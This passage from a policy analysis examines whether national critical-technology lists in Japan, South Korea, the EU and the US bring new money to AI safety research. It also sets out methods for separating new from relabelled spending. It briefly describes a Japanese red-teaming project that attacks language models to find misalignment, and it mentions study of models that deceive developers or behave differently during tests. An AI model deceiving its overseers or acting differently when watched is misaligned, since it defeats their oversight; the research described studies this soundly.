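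The money came before the list. The science ministry, MEXT, has to report to parliament on JST's share every year. Its latest report, *国立研究開発法人科学技術振興機構令和６年度特定公募型研究開発業務（経済安全保障重要技術育成プログラム）に関する報告書及び同報告書に付する文部科学大臣の意見* (2025), records a first payment of ¥125 billion on 30 March 2022, before parliament had passed the act and almost six months before ministers adopted the first list. A second ¥125 billion followed in March 2023, five months before the second list. The list could therefore affect how officials divided the first payment, but not Japan's decision to set it aside.

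The money seems to have been new to research. A summary of the first list, JST's *経済安全保障重要技術育成プログラムに係る研究開発ビジョン（第一次）*, states that the programme has a new, complementary role and does not carry out development already under way through existing policies. This is a rule against relabelling existing projects, although a ministry could still use K Program money for a project it would otherwise have paid for itself.

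### How "AI security" came to include misalignment

The first list included a body of knowledge and techniques for AI security. The official plan for this item is the Cabinet Office and MEXT's *「人工知能（AI）が浸透するデータ駆動型の経済社会に必要なAIセキュリティ技術の確立」に関する研究開発構想（個別研究型）* (2022), published a month after the list. It divides the subject into protecting AI systems from attack and using AI to protect other systems.

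The plan is mostly about cybersecurity. Its examples include inputs doctored to make an AI system misread them, training data poisoned by an attacker, and federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. It mentions the effects of attacks on society, but not models that behave badly when nobody has attacked them. AI security was an official priority before it was a listed technology, since the plan cites a 2021 cybersecurity strategy and an April 2022 AI strategy in which the government had already called for work on it.

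The ceiling for the whole item was about ¥2.5 billion (some $16 million), or half a percent of the K Program's budget. That is low for the programme. CISTEC, a Japanese centre for research on security and trade, says an item usually receives between a few billion and tens of billions of yen over about five years.

JST did not invite proposals until November 2023, more than a year after the plan came out. The plan had required a study of the field first, and MEXT's *国立研究開発法人科学技術振興機構令和５年度特定公募型研究開発業務（経済安全保障重要技術育成プログラム）に関する報告書及び同報告書に付する文部科学大臣の意見* (2025) describes how Tsutomu Matsumoto (the officer in charge and a security researcher) and others held public seminars and consulted experts to decide what "AI security" should cover. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the month after the plan came out.

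The call for proposals was broader than the plan. It covered harm to AI systems from attacks and harm to people and society from the misuse of AI. JST offered funding in three categories.

| Category | Maximum per project | Projects expected | Projects chosen by June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General research | Whatever the research needs | About 5 | 3 |
| Research that builds a large data platform | ¥500 million | About 2 | 2 |
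| Organising knowledge about AI security | ¥250 million | About 1 | 1 |

JST announced the first four awards in *経済安全保障重要技術育成プログラム（Ｋ Ｐｒｏｇｒａｍ）における新規採択課題の決定について* (2024), almost exactly two years after the ministers adopted the list. Naofumi Homma of Tohoku University is studying attacks that use machine learning to extract secrets from hardware, for instance by measuring a device while it runs. Isao Echizen of the National Institute of Informatics is building a platform to detect and prevent the spread of fake images, video, speech and text. Seira Hidano of KDDI Research, part of a telecoms group, is organising what is known about AI security so that the public can be warned about risks.

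The fourth project, led by Jun Sakuma at what is now the Institute of Science Tokyo, concerns misalignment, which JST defines as behaviour that departs from human expectations and ethics. Sakuma's team argued that a developer who downloads a large model, and perhaps modifies it, cannot easily judge this risk alone. The institute's project page, *Red Teaming Framework for Misalignment of Large Language Models*, says the team is building a system that subjects a submitted model to many kinds of attack and scores its responses. It looks for faults including false or harmful statements, discrimination, leaks of personal information and failures to follow instructions. The work is due to continue until fiscal 2029.

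This is evaluation research, fairly close to what AI companies do before releasing a model. It is further from the study of models that deliberately deceive their developers, although a test for ignored instructions could catch some deception. A team with such a tool could, for example, check whether retraining a model on medical records had made it more likely to reveal them.

When JST chose the project, its provisional title was about security technology for operating large generative models safely. By March 2025, the title referred to the misalignment of large language models and to red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. The new title may only reflect a narrower project, since JST had warned that titles might change as officers and researchers refined their plans. But JST had already described the project as work on misalignment when it announced the award,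 which suggests that other safety researchers could seek money reserved for security without disguising their subject.

JST selected only one of the expected five general projects in the first round, so it reopened that category on the day it announced the awards. It selected two more in the second round, according to its *経済安全保障重要技術育成プログラム（K Program）における新規採択課題の決定について* (2025). One team will train diagnostic software on small numbers of patient records that never leave the hospital. The other will let telecoms companies detect abnormal network traffic together without exchanging data. Both projects use federated learning, which the 2022 plan listed as an example. They protect privacy, but neither is research on alignment, evaluation or interpretability.

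Only one of the six projects is strictly AI safety research, and it can receive at most ¥500 million, a thousandth of the K Program's funding. On a more generous count, the work on fakes and the survey of AI security also qualify, bringing the total to three.

The selection panel does not deserve all the blame. The plan had described Japan's community of AI security researchers as growing but still underdeveloped, partly because specialists found it hard to enter a subject that spans two fields. A shortage of researchers could explain the unfilled places in the general category, but so could strict standards or unattractive conditions. If there are few suitable teams, a larger budget for the item would not have funded much more safety research, at least at first.

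The selection criteria also favoured applied work. Reviewers judged whether a proposal would help achieve the goals of the list and the plan, and whether people in a variety of fields could use the results. They also examined the team, its budget and its plans for protecting sensitive information. A basic research project on interpretability would have struggled to meet the first two criteria. The choice of government bodies expected to advise on the research also suggests a preference for applied work. The Cabinet Office and MEXT's *令和５年11月に公募を開始した研究開発構想に係る指定基金協議会に参加が想定される関係行政機関等について* (2023) names the cabinet's cybersecurity centre, the police, the defence procurement agency, and the ministries for communications, foreign affairs and the economy. Most of these bodies have more use for protection against hackers than for a theory of how neural networks represent ideas.

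Even so, Japan provides unusually good evidence that a listing can bring money to an AI safety project. The ministers listed AI security, officials reserved ¥2.5 billion for it, JST invited proposals under that heading, and one of the winners works on misalignment. Each document refers to the one before. Without the listing, the money would probably have gone to another listed technology, such as drones or undersea sensors, because the fund could be spent only on technologies on the list. It is unclear whether Sakuma's team would have found the money elsewhere.

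### Awarded and spent in Japan

Japan's figures also show how slowly money can move after it is set aside. The table covers JST's half of the programme. "Awarded" is the full value of the projects chosen that year, most of which will run for about five years.

| Fiscal year, starting in April | Projects chosen | Awarded | Spent | Left in the fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 16 | ¥44.6 billion | ¥0.7 billion | ¥249.0 billion |
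| 2024 | 36 | ¥69.2 billion | ¥10.3 billion | ¥238.9 billion |
| 2025 (forecast) | – | – | ¥27.9 billion | ¥211.3 billion |

By March 2025, three years after the first payment, JST had committed nearly half of its ¥250 billion but had spent less than 5 percent. In 2024 it spent about a third less than it had forecast a year earlier. Some of the delay was deliberate. JST interviewed some applicants twice, invited some rejected ones to improve their proposals, and had its officers revise the winning plans before research began. After an earthquake in January 2024, for example, officers revised the drone projects to reflect what rescuers had needed.

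The listing had no visible effect on AI safety spending in 2023, a year after it was made, which could have wrongly suggested that it had failed. Counting the whole ¥500 billion as spending on critical technologies would have been a much larger mistake, because it would have overstated the effect.

A fund like this does have an advantage over yearly budgets, because JST can keep what it does not spend. A project chosen in 2024 therefore does not depend on a vote in parliament in 2027. For research that takes years to produce results, this may matter more than a somewhat larger grant that a new government could cancel. However, reviewers assess the AI security projects in their third year and can slow or stop work that disappoints them.

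Jiji Press' *経済安保強化へ23技術追加 AIによる偽情報検知も* (2023) reported that the draft of the second list added 23 technologies, including AI for detecting false information and AI for detecting cyberattacks. In both cases the government wanted AI as a tool. Such entries can fund the detection of harm caused by other people's AI systems, but they give no reason to study why a model misbehaves.

In 2026 the cabinet called for a successor to the K Program, and parliament amended the act so that more funds can come under its system of advisory councils. Previously a fund had to exist for research on these critical technologies, but now such research only has to be part of what the fund supports. This may make the next stage harder to measure, because officials could bring an older fund into the system and report a larger total for critical technologies without adding any money.

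The government is also changing its broad categories. The present guideline has 20, including AI and machine learning. Hamamoto reports that a July 2026 draft replaces them with 13, including "digital and cybersecurity". If AI safety researchers want their own entry in the successor programme, rather than a place under security, they will have to ask for it while ministries are still designing the programme.

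### South Korea's named safety subfield

South Korea named AI safety more explicitly than Japan did. In October 2022 its government chose 12 national strategic technologies, including AI, and listed 안전·신뢰 AI ("safe and trustworthy AI") as a subfield. The United States had listed "safe and/or secure AI" earlier that year, but South Korea followed its list with a law, the Special Act on Fostering National Strategic Technologies of 2023. The act concerns technologies that decisively affect the country's prosperity, diplomacy, security and future industries, according to the business news site Bizhankook. By May 2025 the list contained 12 fields and 50 more specific technologies, according to Financial News (2025).

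The law does not create a separate fund like JST's. The money is spread across the research budgets of many ministries, and the government adds up the parts that concern listed technologies. Digital Today's *Government steps up push to foster NEXT national strategic technologies* gives the total for 2026 as 8.6 trillion won, or about $6 billion. That is nearly a quarter of the 35.3 trillion won the government proposed for all research and development that year.

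A ministry can easily inflate a total of this kind by relabelling existing projects as AI. There is less room for this in Japan, where a project has to win money from a fund with a known balance.

The wider budget also changed a lot for reasons unrelated to the list. University of Seoul (2025) reproduces the science ministry's figures for all government research.

| Budget year | All government research and development | Change from the previous year |
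|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 26.5 trillion won | –9.4% |
| 2025 | 29.6 trillion won | +11.5% |
| 2026 (proposed) | 35.3 trillion won | +19.3% |

The 2024 cut came the year after the special act. Designation may have shielded the listed technologies from some of it, but the law did not stop the government from cutting overall research funding. In the two years after the cut, almost any field could have gained money without being on a list. Crediting the list with an increase would require at least showing that funding for listed technologies grew faster than funding for similar unlisted ones.

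The 2027 budget appears to pass that test for AI. The government approved its proposal on 1 September 2026, and Money Today (2026) reports that it assigns 4.1 trillion won (about $3 billion) to AI, the largest sum for any strategic technology. This is 69.1 percent more than in 2026, so AI received about 2.4 trillion won that year. Research spending as a whole rises by 11.1 percent. If AI funding had grown at that rate, it would be about 2.7 trillion won in 2027, roughly 1.4 trillion less than proposed.

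The list is nevertheless a poor explanation for the jump. AI had been a strategic technology since 2022, so its status did not change between the two budgets. The political leadership did change, and a president who wants to spend more on AI will do so whether or not it is on a list. President Lee Jae-myung took office in June 2025, and JST's *韓国李政権の科学技術政策* (2026), a Japanese review of his science policy, puts AI at the centre of that policy, together with basic research and the training of researchers.

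The government also revised the list just before the budget. It approved the direction of the revision in April 2026 (Digital Today's *Nanotechnology master plan to upgrade national strategic technology framework*) and announced 55 technologies in 10 areas in June (Digital Today's *NEXT Project to secure world-leading tech by 2030 and world-first by 2040*). Going from 12 fields to 10 is bound to move some projects into a different category. Part of the 69 percent could therefore be work that officials previously counted under another heading, unless they recalculated the 2026 figure to match the new categories.

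Financial News' *Government to invest 12 trillion won in public AI* (2026) gives another figure from the same day, 21.3 trillion won for AI and three large industrial projects in 2027. This total includes a 2.6 trillion won special account for semiconductors and support for a regional cluster of chip factories. It could be cited as evidence that South Korea is investing heavily in AI, but much of the money has nothing to do with research on AI systems, let alone their safety.

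None of these totals gives a separate sum for safe and trustworthy AI. Decisions about large projects suggest that safety was not the main concern. A special committee on strategic technologies approves a roadmap for each field and picks candidates for major projects. In February 2024 it finished the last of the 12 roadmaps and chose four more candidates, according to Asia Business Daily's *Completion of the 12th National Strategic Technology Roadmap*. The newspaper's headline featured one of the four, K-Cloud, a project to run cloud computing on Korean AI chips.

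A government plan for AI and AI chips, published by the presidential science council, PACST, gives safety a clearer place. One of its nine fields of technology covers explainable AI, the removal of bias, AI for cybersecurity, and the detection of deepfakes. Explainable AI overlaps with interpretability, so a Korean researcher who studies a model's internal workings could cite this plan as well as the list. But safety is not among the results that the plan expects from research, which include better chips, smaller models and, in the longer term, chips modelled on the brain and artificial general intelligence.

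Some Korean safety research also had official support before the list. In May 2021, the science ministry published a strategy for trustworthy AI that called for research on making AI systems explainable, fair and robust. The subfield that appeared on the list in October 2022 covers mostly the same topics, so the list's compilers may well have been describing a programme the ministry already had. If so, a later grant for explainable AI would be evidence of the strategy's influence at least as much as the list's.

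South Korea could settle much of this by publishing a table of each subfield's budget from 2021 onward, keeping the same projects in each category throughout. Until then, the available evidence shows only that the country named safe and trustworthy AI in its list, backed the list with a law, and spent much more on AI in general.

### Europe's platform without a budget

The European Union's STEP scheme mostly connects projects to existing funds. When the European Commission proposed it in June 2023, it asked for €10 billion in new money. The regulation that governments and the European Parliament agreed in 2024 provided €1.5 billion, all for the European Defence Fund.

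Otherwise, STEP changes the terms on which projects can use existing money. National and regional governments may move part of their EU development funds to STEP technologies, and the EU will then pay a larger share of the cost. Good proposals that an EU programme could not afford to fund can receive a seal of quality, meant to help them find money elsewhere.

This can redirect spending. If a region moves €20 million from road repairs to a company that makes AI testing software, the company gains even though the Union spends nothing extra. But STEP does not reserve any money for AI safety, and AI is only one of many eligible technologies. A region with a battery factory has an obvious use for the more generous terms, whereas few regions have a company that sells evaluations of AI models. Any safety project would also have to win its grant under the rules of another programme, so officials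 could count it as a success for both STEP and that programme.

### Loans and focus areas in the United States

The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital is one of the clearest examples of a list tied to money by law. Congress wrote a list of "covered technology categories" into the defence act for fiscal 2024, and the office may lend to companies working in those categories. Its first call offered equipment loans of $10 million to $150 million, from a total of about $984 million. The categories included autonomous mobile robots, cybersecurity and decision science, but not AI safety.

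Lending makes the headline figures even harder to compare, because Congress has to appropriate only enough to cover a loan's expected losses, not its full value. A July 2025 budget law appropriated $500 million to the office's loan programme and allowed it to use that money to support up to $100 billion in loans, chiefly for critical minerals and related industries. The office's first direct loan was $150 million to MP Materials to expand its processing of rare earths.

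Borrowers have to repay loans, which excludes most AI safety research. A company that built secure computers for testing dangerous models might qualify for a loan to buy equipment. A university group studying deception in AI models has nothing to sell, so it could not repay one. Adding "interpretability" to the list of categories would not change this.

NSF's technology directorate is more promising because it gives grants. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 gave it ten technology areas to focus on, the first being "artificial intelligence, machine learning, autonomy, and related advances". Congress authorised about $20 billion for the directorate over five years, but its actual budget was below $1 billion in both fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2024. NSF had set up the directorate in March 2022, five months before the act, and moved existing programmes into it, including grants to small businesses,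 so part of its budget was not new funding.

The act does not name AI safety as a focus area. The closest programme the directorate funded was on the responsible design of technology. The directorate ran it with several charitable foundations, and it covered AI, biotechnology and disaster prevention. In 2024 the programme awarded less than $20 million across all subjects, and many of the awards were for work on ethics and involving local communities. Such work can prevent harm, but little of it would help anyone interpret a model or test it for deception.

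### Which came first, the list or the money

The schemes differ in the order of events, and this affects what a listing could have caused.

| Scheme | Is AI safety named? | Money attached | Safety projects funded | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's K Program | Only as "AI security" | ¥500 billion in total, up to about ¥2.5 billion for AI security | One clearly, with up to ¥500 million | First payment, then the list, then a share for AI security |
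| South Korea's strategic technologies | Yes, as "safe and trustworthy AI" | 8.6 trillion won in 2026, spread across ministries | No separate figure in the official totals | Safety strategy in 2021, list in 2022, law in 2023 |
| EU's STEP | No, only AI in general | €1.5 billion in new money, for defence | Nothing reserved | Existing programmes, then the list |
| Office of Strategic Capital | No | About $984 million in its first loan call | Unsuited to research | List of categories, then the loans |
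| NSF's technology directorate | No, only AI in general | About $20 billion authorised, under $1 billion a year in 2023 and 2024 | A little on responsible design | Directorate, then the list |

South Korea named safety most explicitly, but Japan has the clearest record of funding it, probably because of what happened after the listing. Japanese officials gave AI security its own funding ceiling, a separate call for proposals and a person in charge, so proposals about AI security competed with one another. Korean safety researchers had an official subfield, but the published budgets show no money set aside for them, and they may have had to compete with projects to build chips and larger models.

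The Japanese case also suggests that a good time to approach a government is after it has funded a list but before it has settled what the entries cover. Before September 2022, ministers were choosing among whole fields, and few of them would have heard of misalignment research. An advocate seeking money for it had a better opportunity the following year, when the money was in the fund and the entry was on the list, but Matsumoto was still holding public seminars on what "AI security" meant.

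## How to tell redirected money from relabelled money

Japan's spending on AI security was easy to trace because JST had a dedicated fund and a separate call for proposals. For most listings, including the August 2026 CET list, an analyst has to estimate the effect from ordinary budgets and grant records. The estimate takes one subtraction:

> Additional safety spending = rise in labelled spending − old work relabelled − growth expected anyway − new work that is not safety research

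Labelled spending is everything an agency counts under the listed subject, whether or not it belongs there.

### A worked example

In this invented example, an agency labels $10 million a year as interpretability research before a listing. Two years after the listing, it labels $30 million and announces that it has tripled its support.

An analyst reads the awards and finds that $8 million pays for projects on the statistics of neural networks that the agency already funded under another name. Another $3 million pays for new projects that use interpretability methods to make models run faster, which is capability research. Spending on similar unlisted subjects grew by half over the same two years, so the original $10 million would probably have grown to $15 million anyway.

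| | $ million a year |
|---|---|
| Rise in labelled spending | 20 |
| Old work relabelled | −8 |
| Growth expected anyway | −5 |
| New work that is not safety research | −3 |
| **Additional safety spending** | **4** |

The listing therefore produced $4 million of additional safety research, a fifth of the headline rise.

The analyst can check this by ignoring the labels and counting only actual safety research. That rose from $10 million to $19 million, since $11 million of the final $30 million went to other work. Of that $9 million rise, $5 million was expected, which again leaves $4 million.

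The answer depends on how the analyst classifies the old projects. Suppose the $8 million had paid for genuine safety research all along, without the label. The true baseline would then be $18 million, and growth of one half would have taken it to $27 million without any listing. The agency now spends that amount on safety research, so the listing would have had no effect.

The $4 million may also have come from other safety research. If the agency took $3 million of it from evaluation grants, interpretability researchers gained $4 million but AI safety research as a whole gained only $1 million.

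When budgets are shrinking, a subject's funding would be expected to fall without the listing. If similar subjects lost 40 percent of their funding and interpretability stayed at $10 million, the listing may have preserved $4 million a year in funding. This could easily happen at NSF if Congress accepts the president's proposed cuts.

### Definition, baseline and classification

The analyst should define safety research before looking at any awards, because knowing the totals makes it tempting to adjust the definition. One workable rule is to count a project if its main aim is to detect, explain or prevent harmful AI behaviour that the system's developers did not intend. A study of why a model behaves differently during tests would count even if it offers no remedy, but a project that uses the same techniques to shrink a model would not. Researchers disagree about where safety work ends and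 capability work begins, so it makes sense to calculate the totals twice, with a strict definition and a loose one.

The baseline should cover several years before the listing, because in a small subject one large research centre can double a single year's total. Without a baseline, changes are hard to measure afterwards, as GAO found when it surveyed defence contractors in 1992. Grants also need converting into yearly amounts. NSF pays some grants in full at the start and others in instalments, so a year with many upfront payments can look like a rise in funding.

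Next, the analyst classifies the awards by content, because titles are a poor guide. A project called "Interpretable models for crop forecasting" may be mainly about crops, while one called "Sparse representations in deep networks" may study how language models store ideas. Ideally, two people read each project's abstract with the title, date and name of the solicitation removed, so that they cannot tell whether the award came before or after the listing. A language model could do the first sort if people check a sample of its decisions.

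Abstracts can mislead, because the applicants who write them have a reason to use the funder's favourite words. For some of the awards, the analyst should therefore also read the papers the researchers later published.

### Relabelling in Chinese tax records

The best evidence on the scale of relabelling comes from China's InnoCom programme, which offers approved high-technology firms a corporate income tax rate of 15 percent, compared with a standard rate of 25 percent since 2008. To qualify, large firms must spend at least 3 percent of their revenue on research and development, medium firms 4 percent and small firms 6 percent.

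*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) examined tax records from 2008 to 2011 for about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year. Firms clustered just above the threshold for their own size, not at the thresholds for other sizes. Large foreign-owned firms started to cluster only after losing the low tax rates they had until 2008. The tax break is the obvious explanation for this pattern. Among firms in the range that the thresholds affected, it raised reported research spending in 2011 by about 25 percent for large firms, 17 percent for medium ones and 10 percent for small ones.

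Some of this reported research was relabelled spending on other things. Chinese firms record research as an administrative expense, along with costs like business travel and office equipment. At each threshold, the firms' other administrative expenses dropped abruptly. For large firms the drop was 0.8 percent of sales, about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. Using a model of how firms choose between doing research and relabelling, the economists estimated that 24.2 percent of reported research spending was relabelled. They acknowledge that part of the drop could have an innocent explanation, such as firms moving money from administration to research or recording research they had previously overlooked.

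The 24.2 percent figure is not a reliable estimate for AI safety grants. The Chinese firms could save a great deal of tax by relabelling, but they also had to pass a special audit. An American programme manager gains much less by calling a grant "interpretability", and probably risks much less too. It is unclear which difference matters more.

The Chinese figure is still a useful warning, because relabelled money can be a modest share of total spending but a large share of the increase. In the invented example, the relabelled $8 million was 27 percent of all labelled spending but 40 percent of the increase.

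The method used in China applies here better than the number it produced. An analyst can check whether a related category shrinks as the labelled one grows. If NSF reported $8 million more for interpretability and $8 million less for general machine learning, with many of the same researchers in both, relabelling would be the most likely explanation. The evidence would be weaker than in China, though, because the CET list has no threshold at which to look for a sudden change.

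Chen and colleagues also found that when relabelling is easy, a threshold can stimulate research for less money than an ordinary tax credit, partly because officials can focus their checks on fewer firms. A similar argument favours a dedicated solicitation for safety research. A funder can read 20 project reports closely, but is unlikely to do so for 500 grants across the agency that happen to carry the right keyword.

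### Made in China 2025 and the growth expected anyway

To estimate what would have happened without a listing, the analyst needs subjects or firms that the government did not favour. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan announced in May 2015, closely resembles a technology list because it named ten priority industries, including robotics, aerospace and new materials.

The Chinese government never published the names of the firms it supported under the plan. For *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?* (2022), Branstetter and Li therefore searched the annual reports of companies listed on Chinese stock exchanges for mentions of it. Their main sample had 1,657 manufacturers, of which 718 had mentioned the plan and apparently expected to benefit. Branstetter and Li compared how these firms changed after first mentioning the plan with how the others changed over the same years. This difference-in-differences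 design removes any fixed advantage the favoured firms had and any trend that affected all firms equally.

| Outcome for favoured firms, relative to others | Result |
|---|---|
| Subsidies for research and innovation | About 20 percent higher |
| Total subsidies | No significant change |
| Research spending as a share of sales | 0.45 percentage points higher, from an average of 3.9 percent across the sample |
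| Patents, productivity and profit margins | No significant change |

The paper's abstract reports little evidence of increased research spending, but this does not match the paper's results. In a later column, *The actual effect of China’s “Made in China 2025” initiative*, Branstetter and Li say that research spending rose relative to sales.

The first two rows of the table are the most relevant to a listing. Innovation subsidies rose under the plan, but firms' total support did not measurably rise, so that increase alone does not show that the plan brought in new money. According to Stanford SCCEI's *Has “Made in China 2025” Caused China’s Manufacturing Firms to Be More Productive?*, a summary of the version published in 2024, this is consistent with the government reallocating subsidies rather than adding to them. Relabelling could also have contributed, because the economists sorted subsidies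 by the reasons firms gave in their accounts. A general subsidy that officials began to describe as support for innovation would have counted as an increase in innovation subsidies.

SCCEI also notes that the favoured firms were already larger and received more subsidies before the plan. Comparing them with other firms only after 2015 would have credited the plan with those earlier advantages. Interpretability has the same problem if the White House listed it because it was already growing quickly. Difference-in-differences does not solve this, because it removes a fixed lead but not faster growth that began before the listing. Branstetter and Li had this problem with Chinese patents, because the two groups of firms were already diverging before the plan could have had an effect.

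In the same study, only 109 of the 285,977 subsidy descriptions in firms' accounts by the end of 2018 mentioned Made in China 2025. Searching grant abstracts for references to the CET list would probably miss most of its influence too. The result for innovation subsidies also lost its statistical significance when the economists counted every firm in the ten industries as favoured, whether or not it had mentioned the plan. Firms that expect money are more likely to mention the policy that might provide it. For the same reason, measuring the effect of a listing only among researchers who have started using its vocabulary would be misleading.

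The study is weak evidence for how a list would affect AI safety research. It covers manufacturers large enough to be publicly traded, in a country whose government has many ways of supporting firms besides a list. It is most useful as a model for the analysis, particularly because it checks total support alongside support for the favoured category.

### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

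Even when an agency sets aside new money, researchers have to be willing to do the work. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much money this takes, using grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Scientists can send the NIH proposals on almost any health-related subject, or they can answer a solicitation that reserves money for a stated topic. Myers measured how closely each solicitation resembled a scientist's earlier publications, using software that gives most weight to rare topics that both documents mention often. He then estimated how this resemblance and the money on offer affected whether the scientist applied.

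He also had to allow for competition, because a larger sum attracts more applicants and lowers everyone's chance of winning. A comparison that ignores this makes scientists look less interested in money than they are.

Even after this correction, scientists were very reluctant to change research direction. Getting one to shift by one standard deviation of similarity, which Myers calls "a qualitatively small difference", took a fourfold increase in funding, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract of his working paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). In an online appendix, Myers gives the example of a scientist who has tested a Zika vaccine on monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine on monkeys would be a very similar next project. Persuading the scientist to test a vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus instead would take roughly the fourfold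 increase, although the animals and many of the skills would be the same.

The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that researchers' similarity to the funded subject affected their decision to apply far more than money did. Being in the top 1 percent for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. So when a funder announces a new subject, most applicants will already be close to it.

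This probably also holds for AI safety research, but researchers may need less money to move. Myers notes that single pieces of biomedical equipment often cost more than $100,000, whereas a machine-learning researcher who moves from image recognition to interpretability can keep most of the same software and mathematics. But even a large grant may not buy access to the internals of a leading model, and moving from outside machine learning would be harder still. Nobody has produced a comparable estimate for computer science, so the fourfold increase suggests only that small grants may not attract newcomers.

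The study also concerns solicitations that reserve money for a subject, and the CET list reserves none. NIH issues other announcements that name a subject without reserving money for it, but Myers left these out of his main analysis. The CET list is more like these announcements, so his results describe what might happen if an agency follows the listing with a funded solicitation, not the effect of the listing alone.

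NIH staff told Myers that they used solicitations to fill gaps in areas where they had few active grants. Interpretability, by contrast, already attracts many researchers, so more of its future growth would happen without government help.

Accounts differ on whether scientists stay in the new subject. Dinerstein (2019), describing Myers's working paper in *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, wrote that many returned to their main interests when the grant ended. In a later lecture, *The Economics of Science* (Myers, 2024), Myers said the changes were persistent. His statement deserves more weight because it is more recent and concerns his own research, but a cautious analyst would still check what grant winners publish after the money runs out.

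An analyst could adapt Myers's approach to find out who received the money from a listing, by comparing each winning proposal with the applicant's earlier papers and sorting the winners into established safety researchers and newcomers. Money for established researchers can still pay for additional work, for instance by letting them hire more students, but it may also replace a charitable grant they would otherwise have won. Software that compares vocabulary could mistake an old project described in new words for a change of subject, so a person who knows the field should check whether the planned experiments have changed too.

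### A test of the August 2026 list

The latest CET list offers an unusually good comparison because the White House added interpretability to it and dropped AI assurance and assessment. The AI Action Plan and the last two priorities memoranda treated interpretability and evaluation more alike. If federal spending on interpretability now pulls ahead of spending on evaluation, the list is a more plausible cause than any of those documents.

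The analyst should also include subjects whose status did not change. Otherwise, if an agency moved $4 million from evaluation to interpretability, the gap between the two would widen by $8 million even though total funding for safety research had not changed.

| Group | Subjects | In the 2024 list | In the 2026 list | Expected change if the list matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added | Interpretability | No | Yes | Faster growth than the other groups |
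| Dropped | Evaluation; synthetic training data | Yes | No | Slower growth than the other groups |
| Kept | Perception; planning and reasoning | Yes | Yes | Some growth, if the new instruction to agencies has any force |
| Never named | Causal inference; software verification | No | No | None |

The never-named group is an imperfect comparison because the White House told agencies to focus on AI and autonomy as a whole, and an official could count causal inference as part of that. If funding for causal inference rose as a result, the list's effect would look smaller than it is. The group should therefore include a subject outside AI, such as software verification.

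NSF Award Search is the best source, because it gives the abstract, amount, dates and lead researcher of each NSF grant. USAspending.gov covers grants and contracts from almost the whole government, including DARPA and NIST, but many of its descriptions are too short to classify. SBIR.gov records research awards to small companies, and Grants.gov has the solicitations, which show whether agencies have started asking for interpretability by name. None of these databases includes classified research. AI Forge needs separate tracking, because a company runs its platform and the public databases may not show what each university receives.

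The analyst could also miss prize money, which does not always appear in grant databases, and would have to collect the prize announcements. In the August strategy, the White House asks agencies to develop rapid ways of funding the listed areas and to look for chances to hold competitions with short deadlines. It also calls for better tracking of the people and institutions that receive federal research money directly or indirectly, which may eventually make prize money easier to trace.

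The baseline could run from October 2021, the start of fiscal 2022, to 18 August 2026, when the list came out. The analyst should first check whether interpretability and evaluation were growing at similar rates in those years. If interpretability was already growing faster, only a larger difference in growth rates after the list came out would count as evidence.

The months just after the release provide another check. NSF takes about six months to decide on a proposal, so most researchers who won grants before February 2027 had applied before the list came out. A sudden rise in that period would have to come from officials choosing differently among proposals they already had, or from something unrelated to the list.

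### When to read the result

The first useful reading, in January 2028, can show whether agencies redirected money they already had. By then, the data will cover all of fiscal 2027, which ends on 30 September 2027, including the defence contracts that USAspending.gov publishes after a 90-day delay.

The first grants from any new programme in the 2028 budget may not go out until fiscal 2029, so the main result should wait until January 2030, after that fiscal year's records are complete.

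Waiting that long creates problems of its own, because many other events could affect the figures.

| Event | How it could mislead | What the analyst can do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forge | It was planned before the list, and covers both interpretability and AI assurance | Calculate the result with and without it |
| Cuts and late budgets at NSF | They can hide a gain for a favoured subject | Compare shares of NSF's awards as well as dollars |
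| The Genesis Mission | Safety research may appear under AI for science | Classify those awards by content too |
| The promised AI plan | It could order a solicitation that the list alone would not have produced | Report money from that solicitation separately |
| A serious AI accident | It could raise spending on evaluation, interpretability or both | Look for a change that starts at the accident instead of the listing |
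| A new president in January 2029, or a new CET list | Priorities may change before the final reading | Separate the awards made before and after |

The growing popularity of interpretability among researchers is harder to account for, because if more of them apply for ordinary NSF grants, spending will rise even if no official has read the list. One check is to count interpretability papers by academics who have no federal funding. If their output grows as fast as that of federally funded researchers, popularity is probably the main cause of the rise in spending. The check is imperfect because the list might have encouraged both groups.

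The small number of grants will also limit the test. If 1 percent of the 2,100 research grants that NSF expected to award in 2027 were for interpretability, there would be 21, and chance could easily change that by four or five from one year to the next. A rise from 21 to 26 would therefore be weak evidence, but a rise to 50 that the comparison subjects did not share would be hard to dismiss. The analyst should also repeat the calculation without the largest award, in case one new centre accounts for the whole increase.

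With so many choices, an analyst could probably find a combination that shows whichever result they want, whether that is an effect or none. The best protection is to publish the definition, the comparison subjects and the reading dates before classifying any awards made after the listing. There is still time, since NSF has yet to make most of its fiscal 2027 grants.

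## Restrictions and capability signalling as effects of a listing

A count of grants will miss some effects of a listing. Officials who license exports, screen foreign investment, issue visas and protect research from spies may use the same list as those who award grants to decide which technologies matter. An interpretability group could therefore win a grant because of a listing and then find it harder to work with a partner in Beijing.

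### Which restrictions follow from a listing

In most cases a listing only informs officials, and any legal duty has another source.

| Restriction | What creates a legal duty | Role of a technology list |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | A Commerce Department rule | The CET list may inform the rule |
| US investment screening | Chiefly an export control on the company's technology | The CET list may inform reviews |
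| US visas for Chinese researchers | The applicant's ties to certain organisations | The CET list has no formal role |
| Pentagon research grants | Ties to organisations on any of 13 lists | None, because the 13 lists name organisations |
| NSF grants | Conditions that NSF negotiates for a project | A list in the CHIPS and Science Act guides which proposals NSF reviews |
| Canadian federal grants | A listed research area combined with certain foreign ties | The listing helps trigger the duty |
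| Australian export and visa checks | Separate legal lists | The national interest list has no formal role |

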